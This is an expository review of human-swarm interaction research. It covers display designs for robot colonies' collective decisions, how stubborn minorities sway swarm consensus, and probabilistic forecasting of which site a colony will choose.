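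Neither display clearly helped operators act sooner once the colony was close to committing. Operators who issued *decide* did so about 41 seconds after support had passed 30% with dots and 39 seconds after with icons, a difference that was not significant. Roundtree and colleagues treat this delay as a measure of how well operators foresaw the colony's move at 50%, but an operator who waits may have missed the signal or may be checking the option first. The measure also leaves out every decision in which the operator never issued the command. Operators issued it in about half of their decisions with icons and 38% with dots, so the displays differed more in how often operators issued the command than in how quickly.

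Operators who saw the icons did worse when abandoning options, since the best option made up a larger share of those they abandoned. That difference was not significant either, and operators in both groups gave only about one *abandon* command each in 12 decisions, so a single command could change an operator's share from 0 to 100%. Roundtree and colleagues suspect that half a square is too small to make quality stand out.

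People with icons also relied more on the numbers in the pop-up windows. Each option window covers about 33,000 pixels, so two hide more of the screen than all 800 dots, and the icon screens were slightly fuller. Mental demand was also higher with icons, at 23.6 compared with 19.3. Roundtree and colleagues add that people felt more successful with dots, but they seem to have misread the workload questionnaire's performance scale, on which a high score normally means a poor result. When asked how often they could choose the best option, people with icons rated themselves slightly higher.

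### Two groups at two universities

The comparison is between two separately recruited groups, without random assignment. The icon data come from 28 people whom Cody and colleagues had already tested at Vanderbilt University. For the dots, Roundtree and colleagues recruited 33 others at Oregon State University and dropped five, four because the software failed. The dot group scored a little higher on spatial reasoning and reported more skill at video games, so weaker ability is unlikely to explain its results.

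Unequal practice is a more serious concern. According to Roundtree and colleagues, everyone in the dot group used the corrected algorithm first, while the icon group used the original and corrected algorithms in random order. About half of the icon group had already supervised four colonies for some 20 minutes before the trial compared here. This practice favours the icons by an unknown amount.

The two experiments may have differed in other ways. When a probe question came, people with icons were in the middle of an action 47% of the time and people with dots only 13%, although both groups gave about two *investigate* commands per decision. This gap could mean that the dots led people to watch instead of click, or that the two sets of software recorded actions differently.

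The significance tests for accuracy and decision time also treat all 336 decisions in each group as independent, although each operator made 12 of them. This makes the evidence look stronger than it is, especially for decision time, where the difference was only about 20 seconds and barely reached statistical significance. The tests on probe questions don't have this problem because they compare operators.

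A different weakness of the probes is that 16 of the 24 questions relied on information in a pop-up window. The icon group kept the chosen option's window open longer, so its better answers might reflect the numbers in the window more than the icons. The baseline trials, in which the operator had to build support for an option and then issue *decide*, suggest that this is not the full explanation. In those trials, the dot group had the chosen option's window open for 51% of the decision time, compared with 44% for the icon group, but answered only 68% of the questions correctly, compared with 87%.

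Roundtree and colleagues conclude that the icons provided better transparency, meaning information that is easy to use and improves understanding, partly because people with different abilities performed about equally well with them. People who scored higher on spatial reasoning answered slightly more questions correctly with dots (r = 0.17), but not with icons. However, the icon group already averaged 90%, which left little room for ability to make a difference.

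Other swarm tasks have given mixed results. Roundtree and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment by Walker, Lewis and Sycara in which people predicted where a swarm would go. They did best when the display showed either every robot's position and heading or a single ellipse around the swarm, and worse when it showed only selected robots. In another task, where people sent a swarm to or away from places, abstract displays did worse than displays of individual robots. It makes sense that results differ between tasks, because the operator of a travelling swarm mostly needs to know the robots' positions and headings, while a colony's decision depends on opinions, which dots show only indirectly.

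### Why no combination of display and algorithm was best

The corrected algorithm and the icon display had each performed well in separate analyses. In a 2022 follow-up, Roundtree and colleagues asked whether combining them would produce the best system. They used the same 56 operators and added those operators' trials with the baseline.

| | Dots, corrected | Dots, baseline | Icons, corrected | Icons, baseline |
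|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best option chosen | 75% | 75% | 88% | 93% |
| Best option chosen, hard decisions | 66% | 61% | 81% | 88% |
| Decision time | 4.3 min | 5.7 min | 4.0 min | 5.3 min |
| Level 1 answers correct | 59% | 80% | 92% | 94% |
| Level 3 answers correct | 65% | 52% | 90% | 77% |
| *Investigate* commands per decision | 2.1 | 8.7 | 1.8 | 4.7 |
| Overall workload | 62 | 60 | 57 | 51 |
| Best option's share of abandoned options | 32% | 19% | 44% | 21% |

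Icons with the corrected algorithm gave the fastest decisions and the best predictions. Icons with the baseline gave the most accurate decisions and the lowest workload. With dots and the baseline, the options abandoned were least often the best ones. Roundtree and colleagues conclude that designers have to test a display and an algorithm together, because a display and an algorithm that each work well separately may not be the best combination.

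The lack of an overall winner comes mainly from the algorithms. Icons beat dots on accuracy and on all three levels of situation awareness under both algorithms, so these results give little reason to choose dots for this task. It is harder to choose whether the colony should be able to decide by itself. With icons, the baseline took about 80 seconds longer per decision and was right about 4 percentage points more often. That gain was significant only when the analysis pooled easy and hard decisions, and practice may have contributed to it because the baseline always came last. With dots, the baseline also took about 80 seconds longer but was no more accurate.

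The baseline helped people with dots in one respect, raising their level 1 score from 59% to 80%. This may be because operators who have to build support for an option have good reason to track how much it has, but these people had also had a full trial of practice by then.

The number of *investigate* commands may reflect whether operators could see the commitment threshold. Under the baseline, operators with icons gave 4.7 per decision and operators with dots gave 8.7, although six are enough to reach the threshold from nothing. Operators with dots may have overshot because they had no outline to show them when to stop. But they issued *decide* 36 seconds after the threshold, compared with 34 for operators with icons, and they could read the exact number in the option's window. They may instead have repeated commands while waiting for robots to return to the hub.

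### Advice on showing commitment

Based on their findings, Roundtree and colleagues suggest replacing the four quadrants with the colony's most common stage and its leading option, so that "F8" would mean that the colony favours option 8. An operator could then read the state of four colonies at a glance. But F8 looks the same whether option 8 has 50 supporters and its closest rival has 5 or 48. An operator most needs to know about the rival when it has 48, because the decision is still open.

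Roundtree and colleagues also recommend showing the colony's projected state. The icon display's moving green box already does this, but it appears only when the operator can no longer influence the colony. They propose arrows towards the most supported option or a marker at the predicted hub location, either of which could appear while the operator can still act.

If the display reported zero support as soon as the operator abandoned an option, as they advise, people would probably stop repeating the command. A red bar over the colony's entry in the option's window would confirm that the order had taken effect. But the zero would be wrong for a while, because robots outside the hub keep supporting the option until they return and receive the order. A label such as "abandoned, 6 robots not yet informed" would prevent the same confusion without hiding those robots.

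In the follow-up, Roundtree and colleagues also recommend allowing *decide* only above a level of support such as 30%, and giving operators a way to undo a harmful command, as they already can with *abandon*. The researchers had not tested any of the proposed display changes when they published them.

### A progress bar with the threshold marked

*Improving Transparency in Human-Collective Visualizations* (Bhagat Smith, Baskaran and Adams, 2024) applies several of these suggestions. Its colony icon is a vertical progress bar with the number of the leading option beside it. A yellow section grows with that option's support towards a dotted line at 50% of the colony, where robots begin to commit. An orange section then grows with the number of committed robots, and the colony starts to move when it reaches 50%. In Roundtree and colleagues' description, robots committed at 30% and moved at 50%,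 so the stages of the two systems don't match exactly.

The dotted line shows the operator directly how much support is still missing, which neither the dots nor the quadrants did. But the bar shows only the leading option. At 45%, it looks the same whether a rival has 5% or 40%, and a still image of it doesn't show how fast support is rising.

Bhagat Smith and colleagues built two versions that also predict a command's effect before the operator issues it. The Simple version shows a tick for a helpful command, a dash for a neutral one and a prohibition sign for a harmful one. The Informed version uses arrows and shaded areas to show how far the bar would move. It also names the option the colony currently rates highest and uses a blue bar to show how likely the colony is to choose it.

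The predictions assume that if an option is abandoned, its supporters will divide among the remaining options in proportion to those options' current support. For example, if 60 robots favour option A, 30 favour B and 10 favour C, the predicted result of abandoning A is 75 robots for B and 25 for C. In the real process, the 60 robots would become uncommitted, and which option they then supported would depend on quality, distance and chance. Bhagat Smith and colleagues acknowledge that forecasts based only on the current state may have been inaccurate.

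Bhagat Smith and colleagues presented the results at RO-MAN, a conference on human-robot interaction. Twenty-five people used both new versions in random order, and the researchers compared this new data with the older icon data.

| | Old icons | Simple | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best option chosen | 88% | 89% | 90% |
| Best option chosen, hard decisions | 81% | 81% | 88% |
| Decision time | 4.0 min | 4.4 min | 4.4 min |
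| Commands per decision | 2.6 | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| *Abandon* commands per decision | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Best option's share of abandoned options | 44% | 7% | 13% |
| Correct answers to probe questions | 90% | 64% | 64% |

Bhagat Smith and colleagues conclude that the progress bar improved transparency and performance. Accuracy was almost the same as before, so the claim depends largely on the new tasks being harder. Each colony always had at least four options, whereas in the old experiment chosen options disappeared and later decisions became easier. Equal accuracy on a harder task would be an improvement, but there is no way to tell how much harder the new task was, because nobody used the old icons on it and the paper gives no results for colonies working alone on it.

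The lower probe scores are just as hard to interpret, because the questions had changed too. One yes-or-no question about whether a colony was likely to choose a certain option became a question about which colony could reach the optimal option faster if the operator issued *investigate*. The fall from 90% to 64% therefore does not prove that people understood less, though it also does not support the claim that they understood more.

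When operators with the new displays abandoned an option, it was less often the best one, but they seem to have abandoned the best option more often per decision. Random choices among four options would hit the best one a quarter of the time, so people with the new displays were clearly picking out poor options to reject. But they also rejected about ten times as many options as people with the old icons. Multiplying the averages suggests that operators abandoned the best option about 4 times in 100 decisions with the old icons, 7 times with Simple and 17 times with Informed. These figures are rough, partly because the new command counts leave out decisions in which the operator did nothing.

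The new displays also seem to have reduced the use of option windows, though by less than the paper's figures suggest. Operators right-clicked options 82 times with the old icons, compared with 11 to 13 times with the new ones. The old figure covers a whole trial with an easy and a hard half, while the new ones appear to be averages for one half. Doubling them gives 22 to 25 clicks, which is still a large drop. For the windows that show a colony's stages, the uncorrected counts are roughly level, but the same correction gives an increase from 31 clicks to between 55 and 75. If the correction is right, the progress bar did not replace the colony windows, even though they were the ones it was best suited to replace.

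Only the comparison between Simple and Informed was randomised, and it showed no significant difference in accuracy, decision time or probe answers. On hard decisions, people using Informed chose slightly higher-value options, averaging 97.0 compared with 95.9, but they also abandoned the best option more often, in 14% of cases rather than 7%. Showing the likely outcome in more detail had little clear benefit in this experiment, perhaps because the arrows were confusing or the forecasts were poor.

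### Interfaces since the redesign

More recent interface studies mostly concern other swarm tasks. *SwarmChat* (2025) presents a system that uses a language model to help people communicate with a swarm, and a screen of live data and status updates to help them choose commands quickly. *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces* (2025) reports a user study of a tablet display designed around situation awareness. The display shows the robots' positions and states, moving obstacles, lost and trapped robots, and progress over time, which it conveys partly with a timer. Elapsed time is a poor guide to how close a colony is to a decision, because the process can stall near a tie and then finish quickly.

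*A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) proposes a framework for assessing situation awareness together with task performance. Its operators use a tablet to mark areas for the robots to avoid and swipe to guide robots within a neighbourhood. Measuring both outcomes would also be useful for colony displays, because accuracy stayed the same with the 2024 redesign while probe scores fell.

Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, returned to displays of individual robots. Across two studies, 34 participants watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 coloured drones, one of which disappeared, and then reported its colour and their own workload. After a small increase in the number of drones, they generally rated their workload the same as or lower than after no change. After a small decrease, they rated it the same or higher, as if some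 of the earlier effort had carried over. Large changes in either direction removed this effect. The clips involved no collective choice, but an operator who switches between colonies of different sizes might experience something similar if the display draws every robot.

Hunt and colleagues also note that summary displays can reduce workload, but that not everyone prefers them because operators often need to inspect individual robots to diagnose faults. In the icon experiment, for example, some robots got lost when a hub moved, and the icons did not show them. Dots would show these robots, although Roundtree and colleagues suspect that seeing them still flying to an abandoned option could also prompt people to repeat the command. Repeated commands were rare with both displays (1.2% with dots and 2.7% with icons), and the difference was not significant.

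## How small a biased minority can tip or block a decision

An operator who keeps ordering some robots to back one option creates a minority in the swarm whose opinion stays fixed. Robotics researchers have studied such minorities mostly as faults or attacks. A stubborn robot, often called a zealot, broadcasts the same opinion regardless of the messages it receives. The experiments with zealots involved no operators, so applying their results to operators is an inference.

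*Robot swarm democracy* (De Masi, Prasetyo and colleagues, 2021) suggests that a designer in contact with a swarm could steer its decision by turning ordinary robots into zealots and back, but leaves testing this for later. Zakir and colleagues show that stubborn robots, tampered messages and robots that follow their own observations instead of their neighbours all add the same kind of term to the equations for a large swarm. An operator's commands would probably add a similar term.

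Unlike zealots, an operator can stop, and can watch the result and adjust. The robots an operator recruits also differ from zealots, because Cody and colleagues' *investigate* command produces ordinary supporters, which rivals can make uncommitted again. An operator who wants a constant minority therefore has to keep recruiting replacements.

### Adding a stubborn share to the rate equation

Let $z_i$ be the share of the colony that stubbornly backs option *i*, and let $\Psi_i$ count only the ordinary supporters. The rate equation then becomes

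$$\frac{d\Psi_i}{dt} = \gamma_i \Psi_U - \alpha_i \Psi_i + \rho_i (\Psi_i + z_i) \Psi_U - \sum_{j \neq i} \sigma_j \Psi_i (\Psi_j + z_j)$$

with $\Psi_U = 1 - \sum_i (\Psi_i + z_i)$. Stubborn robots recruit and inhibit like any others, but nothing ever reduces their own number.

Suppose that a colony of 200 robots has settled on option A, and that some of them then start backing an equally good option B stubbornly. To keep the arithmetic short, leave out discovery and abandonment, and let recruitment and cross-inhibition be equally fast. If $z$ is the stubborn share and $w$ is B's total support, A can survive only in a state where

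$$3w^2 - (1 + 2z)w + z = 0$$

This equation has no real solution once $z$ exceeds $1 - \sqrt{3}/2$, or 13.4%. With 20 stubborn robots, A keeps about 153 supporters and B gains only about 4 followers. With 27, the whole colony ends up supporting B. Just below the threshold, A still has 58% and B has 21%, so an operator could easily mistake A's majority for a safe one.

Far fewer stubborn robots are needed to change the outcome before the colony settles. If half of the robots that don't support A support B and the other half are uncommitted, 4 stubborn robots can overturn a lead for A of up to 2 percentage points. Ten can overturn a lead of 6 points, and 20 can overturn a lead of about 15. These figures assume a large, well-mixed colony without chance fluctuations, so the true numbers would vary from run to run.

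### Copying, local majorities and cross-inhibition

Under the simplest rule, a robot copies the opinion of a random neighbour. If robots broadcast in proportion to the quality $v$ of their option, the share of ordinary robots favouring A changes as

$$\frac{d\Psi_A}{dt} = v_A \Psi_B (\Psi_A + z_A) - v_B \Psi_A (\Psi_B + z_B)$$

When the options are equally good, with both qualities set to 1, the ordinary robots' influence on one another cancels out and the right-hand side becomes $z_A \Psi_B - z_B \Psi_A$. The ordinary robots therefore end up divided in the same ratio as the stubborn ones. If no stubborn robot favours the other option, a single one eventually converts the whole swarm, but slowly. If each robot copies a neighbour once a minute, one stubborn robot in a swarm of 200 takes about 140 minutes to halve the number of robots favouring the other option, while ten take about 14.

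A minority can also influence where a swarm gathers to rest. In *On self-organised aggregation dynamics in swarms of robots with informed robots* (2019), some robots avoided one of two sites, and fewer than 20% of the swarm doing so was enough to bring the rest to the other site. In *Controlling Robot Swarm Aggregation through a Minority of Informed Robots* (2022), some informed robots rested only at a black site and others only at a white one. The swarm divided between the sites in the same proportion as the informed robots, which made up roughly 30% of a swarm of 100.

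A robot that follows the local majority is harder to sway. In the version with groups of three, it samples two neighbours and changes its opinion only if both disagree with it. A lone zealot can't convert anyone without a second dissenter nearby, so a small minority gets little hold on a settled swarm. For the same 200 robots and two equally good options, the equations for the three rules give these thresholds:

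| Rule | Stubborn robots on one side that overturn a settled choice | Stubborn robots, split evenly between the options, that prevent any lasting majority |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a random neighbour | 1 | 2 |
| Local majority of three | 35 | 100 |
| Cross-inhibition | 27 | 80 |

The 80 robots in the last cell correspond to the 40% limit that Reina, Zakir and colleagues (2022) derived in *Cross-inhibition leads to group consensus despite the presence of strongly opinionated minorities*. A colony that needs a large majority fails with fewer stubborn robots, because the majority shrinks as they are added. Under cross-inhibition, a colony can no longer reach 70% support when about 27% of its robots are stubborn.

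Reina and colleagues compared copying with cross-inhibition in a swarm of 100 Kilobots, which exchanged messages every 30 seconds for an hour. They split the zealots equally between two colours and started the swarm evenly divided. With 20 zealots, the robots that copied their neighbours never agreed, while those using cross-inhibition quickly chose a colour and kept it. Even 4 zealots left the copying swarm undecided for most of the hour. With 30, the cross-inhibition swarm often reached a large majority, but the majority colour changed more than once. The paper shows only one run of each condition, but all four runs fit the equations.

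### When one option is better than the other

A difference in quality protects a copying swarm from small minorities. If zealots back only the worse option B, and $q = v_B / v_A$, B's total support settles at

$$\Psi_B + z_B = \frac{z_B}{1-q}$$

until it reaches 100%. Suppose that B is 90% as good as A and that the colony of 200 acts when 70% of its robots agree. With up to 6 zealots for B, A can still reach the quorum. With 7 to 13, neither option can. With 14 or more, B wins. Doubling a push can therefore turn a correct decision into a deadlock, and a little more can turn the deadlock into a mistake.

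De Masi and colleagues tested how zealots sway a decision in simulated swarms of 1,000 robots, with 50 runs for every combination of settings. They fixed the zealots for the better option at 1.25% of the swarm and raised those for the worse option from 0 to 50%. The better option was up to twice as good as the worse one. They also varied how many of the ordinary robots were informed. Informed robots could measure an option's quality and broadcast longer for a better one, while uninformed robots broadcast for the same average time whichever option they supported.

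De Masi and colleagues conclude that the worse option wins when its zealots exceed about 10% of the swarm, even if all ordinary robots are informed. This threshold depends on how much better the other option is. In the copying equation, 10% zealots split the swarm evenly when the better option is 25% better, but an option twice as good keeps its majority until zealots reach about 25%. De Masi and colleagues also note that a much better option could still win against roughly that share of zealots.

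Poor sensing made the swarm much easier to sway. When none of the ordinary robots could measure quality, the worse option needed only slightly more zealots than the better one to win, even when it was half as good. An operator's mistake is therefore most dangerous in conditions such as smoke or darkness, where the robots can't correct it. Small tests with Kilobots, 20 using copying and 40 using local majorities, broadly agreed with the simulations.

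The two rules failed in different ways. Under the copying rule, the swarm settled into one predictable split. Under the local majority rule, a swarm that started evenly divided could end up favouring either option when there were few zealots. In the physical tests, support for the worse option averaged about 40% across such runs, although the model predicts that each swarm goes nearly all one way or the other. De Masi and colleagues therefore consider copying more robust against zealots that favour a bad option.

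Antonic, Zakir and colleagues (2024) reach the opposite conclusion in *Collective Robustness of Heterogeneous Decision-Makers Against Stubborn Individuals*. They calculated the outcomes for zealots backing only the worse option and for zealots on both sides, and required 70% agreement for a decision. Swarms following local majorities did best because they rarely became deadlocked. The results probably disagree because each robot read 8 messages per step instead of 1, and because the equations contained no chance events that could carry an evenly divided swarm to the worse option.

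Reading more messages takes more work, but Antonic and colleagues found that in swarms without cross-inhibition, 15 to 20% of the robots could copy a single neighbour instead without making the decisions worse. Cross-inhibition did better than plain copying, but it did worse than direct switching when robots pooled 8 messages.

In Zakir and colleagues' newer results, a swarm whose robots copied their neighbours tolerated little distortion when the options were close in quality. With one option 92% as good as the other, and distortion that slightly favoured the better one, copying produced a stable majority only if at most about 5% of opinion updates ignored the neighbours. Cross-inhibition tolerated up to about 40% when the distorted information made a supporter uncommitted, but only about 17% when it made the robot switch sides directly. This suggests that a swarm would be better able to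 decide after commands that make supporters uncommitted than after commands that make them switch sides. With three or five options, evenly distributed distortion caused deadlock sooner.

Zakir and colleagues point out that when robots copy one another, slim majorities and long delays can be a sign that the options are nearly equal. This sign is ambiguous when the operator is also trying to influence the decision, because the operator's commands may have produced the slim majority.

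### Reopening a settled choice

A correct choice can become wrong when conditions change, and the robots then have to abandon their agreement. The University of Sheffield's *Less chat can help robots make better decisions* gives the example of robots monitoring a forest fire that suddenly changes direction.

Prasetyo, De Masi and Ferrante (2019), in *Collective decision making in dynamic environments*, simulated swarms of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 robots that chose between two sites by copying each other. They swapped the qualities of the sites 12,000 seconds into each 40,000-second run. A swarm of 100 without stubborn robots settled on a site three times as good as the other, and stayed there after the swap because no robot still supported the other site and could be copied.

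Ten stubborn robots, five for each site, were enough to let the swarm change its decision after the sites' qualities were swapped. They kept support for both sites present in the swarm, and after the swap the supporters of the newly better site broadcast for longer and won the others over. The method worked in every 50-run test in which one site was three times as good. When the difference was only 5%, it worked in swarms of 1,000 and 10,000 robots but not in swarms of 100.

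Larger minorities flattened the decision. The copying equation shows how strongly, for a quality difference of 5%:

| Swarm size | Stubborn robots, half for each site | Support for the better site |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 91% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 69% |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 55% |

The simulations show the same pattern. An operator could get this benefit without favouring any option by assigning a few robots to keep checking each one. These robots' reports would also keep the display's quality estimates for losing options up to date.

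Prasetyo and colleagues obtained similar results without stubborn robots by having every robot occasionally switch its opinion at random. In swarms of 10,000 robots, a 0.1% chance of switching at each update worked about as well as ten stubborn robots. More frequent switching made the swarm adapt faster but left it with a smaller majority.

In *When less is more*, Talamali, Saha and colleagues (2021) used models, simulations and 50 Kilobots to study swarms that had to keep agreeing on the best option currently available. The swarms adapted better when each robot had fewer communication links, because of either a shorter range or a lower density of robots. A likely reason is that a robot that has just found a better option meets fewer supporters of the old one, so it keeps its new opinion long enough to spread it.

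In the simulations of Prasetyo and colleagues, by contrast, changing the density of robots a hundredfold made no difference, but at extremely low densities the swarm performed worse because robots often had nobody to copy. However, their minority was stubborn, so it didn't need protection from other robots' influence. In a hub-based colony, where all robots meet in one place, a designer might imitate a short communication range by limiting how many messages a robot reads per visit, but Talamali and colleagues did not test this.

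Cross-inhibition makes a settled choice harder to change. Reina and colleagues started simulated swarms of 200 in agreement on the worse option and measured how long they took to switch. Swarms that used copying and had some zealots on both sides switched quickly. Swarms that used cross-inhibition rarely switched within a reasonable time if the options were close in quality and there were few zealots.

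Adding more zealots on both sides could free a swarm stuck on the worse option. Above a certain number of zealots, a majority for the worse option was no longer stable, while a majority for the better one remained stable. The number required was close to 40% of the swarm when the options were nearly equal, but fell rapidly as the difference in quality grew. An operator who suspects a mistake but doesn't know which option is better might therefore reopen the choice by backing both for a while. Too much of this would keep the swarm from choosing at all.

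In *Plasticity in Collective Decision-Making for Robots*, Soorati, Krome and colleagues built more flexibility into the robots' own decision process to prevent lock-in. The robots also have to notice that something has changed, which is the subject of *Lightweight Change Detection for Adaptive Collective Perception in Dynamic Environments* (2026).

### How hard to push and when to stop

Correcting a colony takes fewer stubborn robots than misleading it. In one example, 200 robots use cross-inhibition to choose between two options with qualities of 1 and 0.9, and recruitment and inhibition are proportional to quality. Overturning the colony's choice takes 24 stubborn robots if it has settled on the worse option and 31 if it has settled on the better one. The difference is only 7 robots, so cross-inhibition alone offers little protection against a determined operator who is wrong.

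An operator would have to send commands often to keep 24 robots committed to an opinion. If each robot meets one other per minute and three quarters of the colony supports the worse option, that option's supporters would make about 16 of the 24 uncommitted every minute. Replacing them would take one or two *investigate* commands a minute, provided enough uncommitted robots were in the hub. The operators in Cody and colleagues' experiment gave about half a command a minute for each decision. An occasional command can therefore decide a close contest but is unlikely to reverse a settled one.

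These thresholds apply only while the robots are still debating. Once robots have committed, no command in Cody and colleagues' experiment releases them, however many supporters the operator recruits for the rival option.

A push that is too weak to win a decision can still block it. Under copying, this happens between the two quorums, where a persistent operator could hold a colony indefinitely. Under cross-inhibition, it is more likely when the operator supports several options at once, as some beacon users did when they kept a simulated honeybee colony from converging. To end the block, the operator can push harder or stop under copying, but has to pick one option or leave the colony alone under cross-inhibition.

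Unlike a zealot, an operator can stop once the swarm will reach the desired decision without help. For the qualities of 1 and 0.9, the balance point without stubborn robots lies at about 30% support for the better option and 37% for the worse, with the rest uncommitted. An operator pushing the better option could therefore stop when it was slightly less than 7 points behind and it would still win, while an operator pushing the worse option would have to continue until it was more than 7 points ahead. A display that marked the balance point would show when further commands were unnecessary, but the position of that point depends on quality estimates that are least reliable early in the decision.

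## Forecasting which option a colony will choose and whether to step in

If a colony is so large that chance hardly matters, the balance point between two options shows which will win. In a colony of ten or fifty robots, the leading option can still lose, so a forecast has to be a probability. Since 2020, Michael Goodrich, Puneet Jain and colleagues at Brigham Young University have been trying to compute such probabilities from what each robot is doing.

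### Robots linked to sites

*A Probabilistic Bipartite Graph Model for Hub Based Swarm Solution* (Goodrich and Jain, 2020) represents the colony as a bipartite graph, here a network in which every link joins a robot to a site. A robot that is assessing or promoting a site has a link to it, and an uncommitted robot has none. At each step, one randomly chosen robot may gain a link and one randomly chosen link may disappear. Robots are more likely to link to sites that already have many links, which mimics recruitment, and links to good sites last longer.

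The colony is a Markov chain, meaning that its next graph is random but depends only on the present one. For nine robots and two sites, Goodrich and Jain computed the probability that more robots favoured the better site than the worse one after a given number of steps. They started the colony either with no links or with all nine robots at the worse site. It converged on the better site more slowly when the site qualities were 0.95 and 0.75 than when they were 0.95 and 0.05. The model has no quorum, so it leaves out lock-in.

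In *Processes for a Colony Solving the Best-of-N Problem*, Jain and Goodrich (2021) simulated 20 robots and five sites for 700 steps, with 400 runs per condition. The chance of losing a selected link was one minus the site's quality. The best site usually won in a set of sites where this chance was 39% for the best site and 71% for the second best, but the second-best site often won in another set where the chances were 53% and 57%.

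The leading site rarely changed after the first 100 steps, even when links broke at the same rate everywhere, in which case each of the five sites won about a fifth of the runs. After step 100, an operator could therefore usually have predicted the winner by naming the current leader. The operator would also need to know whether that site was a good choice, which can't be inferred from its lead.

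### Computing the end from the present state

If $P(x,y)$ is the chance of moving from state $x$ to state $y$ in one step, then the chance $h(x)$ that a given option wins from state $x$, and the expected number of steps $t(x)$ until any option wins, satisfy

$$h(x) = \sum_y P(x,y)\,h(y), \qquad t(x) = 1 + \sum_y P(x,y)\,t(y)$$

In states where the colony has already decided, $t$ is 0, and $h$ is 1 if the option won and 0 otherwise. The values in the undecided states come from solving a set of linear equations, one for each of those states.

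The option in the lead may not be the one the colony is most likely to choose. In a made-up race, option A is better than B, so at each step A's lead grows by one with probability 0.6 and otherwise shrinks by one. The first option to get three ahead wins.

| A's lead | Chance that A wins | Expected steps to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 37% | 6.0 |
| −1 | 61% | 8.3 |
| 0 | 77% | 8.1 |
| +1 | 88% | 6.4 |
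| +2 | 95% | 3.6 |

When A is one behind B, a display of support would show B ahead, but A is still more likely to win, so the operator should probably leave the colony alone.

Jain and Goodrich (2023), in *Designing and Predicting the Performance of Agent-based Models for Solving Best-of-N*, applied the idea to more realistic robots, which take time to travel. They added the hub to the graph. A resting robot is linked only to the hub, an assessing robot only to a site, a dancing robot to both, and an exploring robot to neither. The simplified chain had too many states for them to solve the equations, so they ran it 100 times for each condition and compared the averages with those from 100 runs of the detailed simulation. The 306 conditions covered 50, 100 or 200 robots and two to four sites, with a quorum of 30%.

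The chain predicted success rates and decision times well when the best site was clearly better than the next. When the top two were close, the errors varied much more, and if both sites were good, the colony tended to choose whichever its robots found first. Jain and Goodrich had tuned the chain by hand to behave like the robots, so the agreement partly reflects that tuning. Every forecast also started with all robots at the hub and covered a whole mission, but an operator deciding whether to step in needs a forecast that starts partway through a decision.

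### Why the number of states explodes

Forecasting the outcome partway through a decision requires a description of what every robot is doing. Jain and colleagues' 2024 preprint uses a model in which a robot can be in one of seven conditions. Three of them (observing, exploring and returning without a find) involve no site. The other four (assessing, recruiting, and travelling in either direction) each refer to a particular site. With two sites, each robot therefore has 11 possibilities, and ten robots have about 26 billion combinations.

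It doesn't matter which robot is doing what, so Jain and colleagues removed the robots' identities and sorted the entries. For $m$ robots and $n$ sites of different quality, this leaves

$$\binom{m + 4n + 2}{m}$$

combinations, before counting where the travelling robots are. The saving is huge, but the number still grows very quickly:

| Robots | Sites | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 184,756 |
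| 10 | 4 | 13 million |
| 50 | 4 | 13 million billion |
| 200 | 4 | about 10²⁶ |

For ten robots and two sites, with qualities of 1 and 0.5, simulation can still cover the commonly visited states. Jain and colleagues ran 500 trials from random starting states, and the colony chose the better site in 348 and the worse one in 152. For each state, they calculated the share of runs passing through it that ended at the better site. When they arranged the states on a flat map by similarity, this share was high at one end and low at the other. The current state evidently contains information about the outcome, although this test scored the states on the same runs that produced the map. The quorum is three robots in the paper's text but two in a caption, and with a threshold that low, a couple of chance encounters could settle a run.

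### Compressing the colony into three numbers

Larger problems need a method that can handle states absent from its training data. Jain and colleagues trained a neural network built from GraphSAGE layers, which describe each point in a graph by combining its features with those of its neighbours. Here, each point is a state of the whole colony and each link is a transition between two states. The network takes 40 numbers as input and reduces them to three. The input has four numbers for each of up to ten robots: the robot's activity, the quality of the site it favours, and that site's two coordinates.

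The network was trained to predict from these three numbers whether one state could lead directly to another. It learned to place successive states close together, without data on which site had won. The hope is that states leading to the same outcome will end up in the same region, so that an operator's software could look up the colony's current region and show what usually follows.

The training data came from simulations with 5 or 10 robots and two, three or four sites at varying distances. States in which the colony had chosen correctly tended to lie near one another, as did those in which it had chosen wrongly, but each group formed several clusters, and some of these overlapped. Jain and colleagues describe the result as positive "subjectively" and report no accuracy on unseen runs. Their labels of success and failure also cover states in which a quorum already existed. Separating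 those states is much easier than forecasting, because more than half the robots at the hub are by then recruiting for the winner. Jain and colleagues also say they are speculating when they suggest that a human could use such a map to regulate a swarm.

### A tested forecast of fast and slow decisions

The successor, *Intelligent Sampling for Predicting the Performance of Hub-based Swarms* (Jain, Dwivedi and Goodrich, 2025), does report prediction quality, but for a different question. Its classifier predicts whether a colony will decide quickly or slowly, with the boundary at 400 transitions. All tests used ten robots and the same four sites, which were equally far from the hub and had qualities of 0.913, 0.693, 0.388 and 0.196.

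They also replaced the list of robots with counts, such as the number recruiting for the most popular site. The description has 54 numbers whatever the colony's size, and covers only the four sites with the most supporters. In principle it could be used for a colony of 200, but nobody has tested it on one.

The main experiment compared ways of choosing training examples. For "typical" examples, the researchers ran 100 simulations from the hub and picked ten states from each. Other sets contained random combinations of activities, or extreme states in which nearly all robots were doing the same thing or a site was just short of a quorum. They simulated 30 runs from each starting state for training and 60 for testing. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of a classifier's labels that are correct with the share of each class's members that it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

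| Training examples | Tested on typical states | Tested on extreme states |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Random | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Random, with extra slow cases | 0.55 | 0.97 |
| Extreme | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Mixture of typical, extreme and random | 0.95 | 1.00 |

A score of 0.95 on typical states is good. But the classifier trained on extreme states failed on the states that colonies normally pass through, although it would have seemed almost perfect if tested only on states similar to its training data. Every classifier scored above 0.99 on random states, which suggests that those were easy to classify and that typical states were a better test of the classifiers.

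The classifier doesn't forecast which site will win, which Jain and colleagues list as a limitation, along with their use of a single environment. In *One Future, Every Robot* (2026), each robot predicts the swarm's state four time steps ahead from its own recent observations and its neighbours' messages. The predictions include cohesion, connectivity and task score, which are useful measures for a travelling swarm, but they don't include which site the swarm will choose.

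### Putting a forecast on the screen

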